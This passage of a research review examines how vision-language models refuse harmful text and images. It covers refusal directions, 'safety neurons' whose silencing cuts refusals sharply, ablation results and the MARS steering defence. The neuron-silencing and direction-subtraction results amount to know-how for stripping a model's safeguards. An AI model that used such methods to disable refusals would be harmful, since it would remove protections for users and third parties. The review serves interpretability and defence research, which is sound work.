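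This is good evidence that the shift interferes with refusals of typed requests. It does not show that the model can recognise harm in pictures, because all the harm in this dataset is in the words. If the real picture is blank and α is 1, h_o and h_c cancel and the formula returns the text-only activations.

### The layers where an apology appears

Xu and colleagues looked for the layers in which a model begins to refuse. A VLM normally uses its output matrix only after the final layer, to turn activations into probabilities for the next word. They applied the matrix after every layer and measured how much each word's probability had grown since the previous layer. They took refusal to begin at the first layer where the probability of an apology word, such as "sorry", grew proportionally more than that of any other word.

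They found these layers using captions of toxic images that the models had declined to describe. The prompt told the models to apologise if the input was toxic, so the method locates where a model prepares an apology it has been told to give, and spontaneous refusals might begin elsewhere.

The layers where apologies began varied with the caption and the model, but they coincided with peaks in attention to the toxic words. Hiding those words from the model's attention in five layers at a time reduced successful defences most when the five included the layers where apologies began.

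Images of the same content almost never triggered a successful defence. Xu and colleagues then added the average activations of each image's caption to the activations of its image tokens, which raised the defence rate, again most strongly in the layers they had identified. They conclude that those layers could assess toxic images if the images' activations were closer to those of equivalent text.

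The intervention supports part of this conclusion by showing that the layers can trigger a refusal while the model is processing an image. But the added activations carry the caption's meaning, so the model may be refusing the caption. The cosine similarities are weaker evidence. For the same text and image pairs, similarity was lower in these layers than in CLIP, a separate vision-and-text model, but cosines from different networks have no common scale.

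Xu and colleagues' training method tests the idea more directly by adding a loss that pulls an image's activations towards those of its caption throughout the backbone. A VLM trained this way defended against 21.2% of toxic images on average across seven categories, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same Mistral backbone. The backbone itself scored 33.8% on captions.

The training included no visual safety data. However, the method gives the model a retrieved text with each image, and 5,000 of the roughly 1.16 million retrievable texts were toxic. Even without retrieved text, the trained model remained safer than LLaVA-1.5, so that text does not explain the whole gain.

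### What a cosine of 0.35 means

If images weaken refusals by pushing activations towards compliance, the shift they cause should partly line up with a refusal direction computed from text. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) compared the two directions at three depths in each of five open VLMs. They computed the image shift by averaging the change in activations from adding a harmless image to a request, and the text direction by comparing activations on typed requests that the model refused with those on requests it answered.

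The cosine between the two directions was positive in all 15 cases, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65. Yin and colleagues interpret what the directions share as running from refusal to compliance. This fits their finding that subtracting either direction usually increased refusals.

A cosine of 0.35 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. Moving one unit along the image shift moves the activations 0.35 units along the text direction. The part of the image shift that lies along the text direction accounts for 0.35², or about 12%, of the shift's squared length, and for 3% and 42% at the ends of the range. By comparison, two random directions in a layer with 4,096 values typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value.

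The 35% figure does not measure how much of their refusal mechanism text and images share, or how much damage would transfer. A small component can have a large effect if the whole shift is large. If an image moved the activations by 20 units, the component along the text direction would be 7 units, enough to cross a refusal threshold 5 units away. A large component could also have no effect if the model did not use it at that layer.

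The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because activations in a language model are far from random and differences between almost any two kinds of prompt may share a pattern. A stronger test would compare the image shift with directions for unrelated properties, such as the length or language of a request.

The choice of requests probably raised the cosine as well. Yin and colleagues used requests that the model refused as plain text, so adding an image could only change the outcome from refusal to compliance. An average over these requests is therefore likely to include some movement toward compliance.

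The 15 results are also not independent, because they come from three layers in each of five models. Fifteen fair coin tosses would all come up heads about once in 33,000 attempts, but five would do so about once in 32.

The interventions add evidence that the overlap matters. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the image shift raised refusals of attacks with images from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left them at 15.9%. In a separate comparison across all 15 cases, subtracting the image shift raised the refusal rate by 21.9 points on average and subtracting the text direction raised it by 17.1, while subtracting random directions lowered it by 1.0.

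These rates measure how often an answer starts with a refusal phrase. When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead, it rated 81% to 95% of them as refusals before any intervention, and subtracting the image shift still raised that share, but only by about 8 points on average. The size of the effect depends heavily on whether an evasive answer counts as a refusal.

The paper's check for side effects also looks unreliable. Subtracting the image shift gave exactly the same accuracy as subtracting the text direction in all 30 comparisons, across two sets of ordinary image questions. That is unlikely for two directions with a cosine of at most 0.65, so both tests may have used the same vector by mistake.

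### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues searched the backbones of ten VLMs for individual neurons that cause refusals. They counted each single value that an attention or feed-forward component computes in a layer as a neuron, which gave about a million candidates per model. The search had four steps:

1. **Probe.** They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the activations, and kept the neurons that differed most. This left roughly 2,000 candidates.
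2. **Patch.** They took the highest-ranked candidates, up to 500, and replaced each neuron's activation on harmful requests with its average on safe inputs. If the neuron contributes to refusal, this should make the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal.
3. **Correct for multiple tests.** They compared each drop with the effect of patching 300 control neurons. If none of the 500 candidates mattered, an ordinary 5% threshold would still pass about 25 by chance. They used a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the confirmed neurons.
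4. **Repeat.** They held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and ran the search again, for up to three rounds. Other neurons can take over when the main ones fall silent, so a single search would miss them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

For typed requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them together reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. General ability hardly changed, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU moving by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

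For harmful images with the fixed neutral instruction, the same procedure found between 0 and 9 neurons. Silencing them reduced refusals by 3 to 40 points on similar images, but by no more than 6.3 points on images from other sources. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images in the search, so these neurons may respond to features specific to that dataset.

Silencing the text neurons and testing with images gives the most informative result for transfer. The table shows refusal rates before silencing and the change in percentage points. The figures for typed requests are averages over the eight image conditions in Li and colleagues' earlier refusal test, including one with no image. The harmful scenes came with the neutral instruction.

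| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Typed harmful requests, before | Change after silencing text neurons | Harmful scenes, before | Change after silencing text neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8% | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0% | −87.0 | 56.3% | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3% | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0% | −27.0 | 88.7% | −25.6 |
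| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3% | −43.1 | 57.8% | −13.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3% | −48.9 | 55.4% | −24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (native) | 100 | 9 | 98.3% | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking (native) | 130 | 8 | 97.9% | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B (native) | 123 | 0 | 98.4% | −26.7 | 89.1% | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (native) | 51 | 0 | 72.5% | −65.0 | 10.4% | +0.2 |

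Nine of the ten models refused fewer harmful scenes, and the average drop was about 20 points. The exception, GLM, had refused hardly any to begin with. Neurons located using only text therefore matter for refusing harmful scenes, in both adapted and natively multimodal models.

How much they matter for each modality varies by model. In four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B, silencing them removed at least as large a share of scene refusals as of typed refusals. In the other five, it removed a larger share of typed refusals, and in four of those the share was about twice as large.

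The visual search confirmed at most nine neurons in any model, so it missed most of the text neurons, even though they jointly affected refusals of images. Each one may have had too small an effect on images to pass the test by itself. The low count shows that few neurons had a large individual effect, but it is weak evidence that images use a different mechanism.

Some text neurons may also control the wording of a refusal more than whether the model refuses. Li and colleagues compared the drop in stock refusal phrases with the drop in refusals as judged by GPT-4o. On plain typed requests to Qwen3.5-9B, judged refusals fell only 9% as much as stock phrases did, because the model mostly kept refusing in other words.

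### Five dimensions or fifty?

Li and colleagues also compared how many directions they had to remove to affect refusals in each modality. At a chosen layer, they found the directions that best separated harmful inputs from safe ones, then removed the top k from the activations. They report that the effect on text levelled off after about five directions, while the effect on images kept growing up to 50. They conclude that visual safety occupies at least 50 dimensions.

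For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the change in refusals in percentage points. The last column for each modality is that change minus the change from removing random directions.

| Directions removed | Text: chosen | Text: random | Text: difference | Images: chosen | Images: random | Images: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
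| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The difference for images is 25 points with a single direction, which seems to have most of the effect of 50. Li and colleagues point out that the difference grows from 22 points with 5 directions to 28 with 50, but most of the growth in the raw figures also appears when the directions are random. This model therefore provides little evidence that visual safety needs 50 dimensions.

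The text result is also hard to interpret, because removing five directions cut refusals by only 5 points. Those directions therefore do not contain most of what the model needs to refuse typed requests.

Three other models showed the same pattern in the raw figures, but they had no random comparison. In Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, the effect on images grew from 7 points with 5 directions to 42 points with 50. All four models are adapted Qwen VLMs. Li and colleagues' evidence from natively multimodal models includes only the neuron counts and silencing tests, not a comparison of text and image dimensions.

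### Using text directions on images and video

If adding a refusal direction computed from text makes a model refuse unsafe images but still accept safe ones, the image activations must already carry some information about harm along that direction.

D'Incà and colleagues found that raw activations do little to distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. In Gemma 3 4B, both lay well towards the refusal side. Amplifying the text direction at layer 10 made the model refuse to caption 96.4% of safe images.

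They corrected for this by subtracting the average activations for images of random colours, which have no meaningful content. Unsafe images then lay further towards refusal than safe ones did. The full method, called MARS, has three parts:

- It uses text data to choose one layer.
- It subtracts the random-colour average and checks which side of zero the result falls on along the refusal direction.
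- If the result is on the refusal side, it pushes the activations further that way while the model produces its first token.

The size of the push depends on the distance to the nearer of two text averages, one for refused requests and one for accepted requests, and not on how strongly the image leans towards refusal. An image barely on the refusal side therefore gets a full push, while one barely on the other side gets none. In effect, MARS uses text to build a harm detector for images and connects it to the model's own refusals.

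The table gives refusal rates when models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images, and when they received unsafe videos with harmless text prompts. The last column shows accuracy on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning with images.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | Unsafe videos | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – | 39.8% → 39.8% |
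| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

The image refusals were selective. Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images and only 2.2% of safe ones, although the method was given no examples of unsafe images. The correction was essential in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones.

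Video results were strong in three of the four models and weak in InternVL3.5. The video benchmark contains only unsafe videos, so it does not test whether the models would also refuse safe ones. MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's MMMU accuracy by 12.6 points, though the model still captioned nearly all safe images.

D'Incà and colleagues tested requests for harmful help as well as captioning. For the requests, they used HADES, which pairs harmful images with unsafe instructions. Refusals rose in all five models, including from 16.7% to 88.3% in InternVL3.5. However, HADES is a weaker test of transfer to images because some of the harm is in the typed instruction.

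These experiments show that a text direction can cause a model to refuse images, but not that the model normally uses that direction when it refuses an image by itself. Silencing experiments such as Li and colleagues' are better evidence of what it normally uses.

D'Incà and colleagues found that images lean towards refusal, while Yin and colleagues found that images push activations towards compliance. These findings can both be true because the first is about which side the activations are on, and the second is about how adding an image shifts them. For example, if a harmful typed request scores 10 on the refusal direction and adding an image lowers the score to 4, the image has pushed the activations towards compliance, but they are still on the refusal side.

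The models also differ, and an image may make some refuse less and others refuse more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a white image made LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral, from two families Yin and colleagues studied, answer more harmful requests. The same image made Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models D'Incà and colleagues studied, refuse more borderline prompts.

### How the results fit the three hypotheses

Silencing neurons found with text reduced refusals of harmful scenes in nine models, and a text direction helped distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. Both results are hard to explain if text and images have fully separate routes to refusal.

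A single refusal mechanism for both modalities also fits the results poorly. If there were one, silencing text neurons should remove similar shares of refusals in both modalities, but the shares often differed by a factor of two or more. Differences in how firmly a model refuses each kind of request could explain some of this gap, but they would not easily explain why unsafe images rarely trigger refusal in models whose activations contain enough information to identify many of those images.

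The evidence best fits a refusal step shared by text and images. Under this explanation, a model may detect that an image is harmful, but the signal may be too weak, or too different in form from text, to trigger the step that typed requests trigger reliably. Liu and colleagues' correction, Xu and colleagues' training method and MARS could all work by making the image signal easier for that step to use. For text requests, researchers have also found one internal direction that affected refusals of both plainly harmful requests and compositional ones, whose harm comes from how their parts combine.

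However, none of these studies cleanly separates recognising harm from refusing it. Most compare refused harmful inputs with accepted harmless ones, so the neurons and directions they find could belong to either stage. A model that recognises harm through a shared mechanism but refuses through separate ones might produce many of the same results.

Results from Qwen3.5-9B are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. Silencing the model's text neurons removed 8% of its refusals of typed requests but 35% of its refusals of scenes. Typed requests may have backup routes to refusal that scenes lack, in which case the shared step is only one of several that lead to refusal.

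### The same neurons before and after harmful training

Even if text and image refusals rely on the same neurons in an unmodified model, harmful training may not damage those neurons. Training on harmful images might weaken them, which would also reduce text refusals. It might instead teach the model a new response to images that overrides refusal and leaves the shared neurons intact. None of these five papers measured a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, so they cannot show which outcome occurs. Roh and colleagues tracked a refusal direction through training, but they used audio models and benign data. Gulati and Raval's ten components describe activations only after training.

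The missing experiment would start with a VLM that reliably refuses both harmful typed requests and harmful scenes. Researchers would first locate its refusal direction and safety neurons in each modality. They would then train one copy on harmful text alone and another on harmful image data, updating only the backbone so that its image inputs stay the same. They would also train two more copies on the same questions with safe answers, to show which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

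Comparing the same neurons across these copies makes sense because they all start from the same weights, but it would not work across unrelated models. Yin and colleagues found that the image shifts in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B had a cosine similarity of at most 0.04, even though both models use 5,120 values per layer. Neither model's direction restored refusals in the other.

The hypotheses predict different changes after harmful training on text alone:

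| Measurement on harmful images | One mechanism | Separate mechanisms | Shared refusal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell them from harmless images | Changes as it does for text | Little change | Little change, whatever happens to text |
| Activity of the original refusal neurons | Falls as it does for text | Little change | Falls as it does for text |
| Effect of restoring those neurons' original activity | Refusals return | Few refusals to restore | Refusals return if the model still recognises the harm |

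For harmful image training, the researchers would make the same measurements on typed requests.

A change in the neurons' activity may be a side effect of fine-tuning, so it is important to test what happens when that activity is restored. If researchers copied the original activity into the damaged model and it again refused both text and images, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had disabled something shared. They would also need to repeat the search on each fine-tuned copy, since refusal might have moved to other neurons. Li and colleagues found backup neurons in later rounds, even before any fine-tuning.

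A badly damaged model may refuse too few requests for researchers to compute a new refusal direction. Testing the copies at several points during training would help, and would also show whether the refusal signals for text and images weaken together or one fails well before the other.
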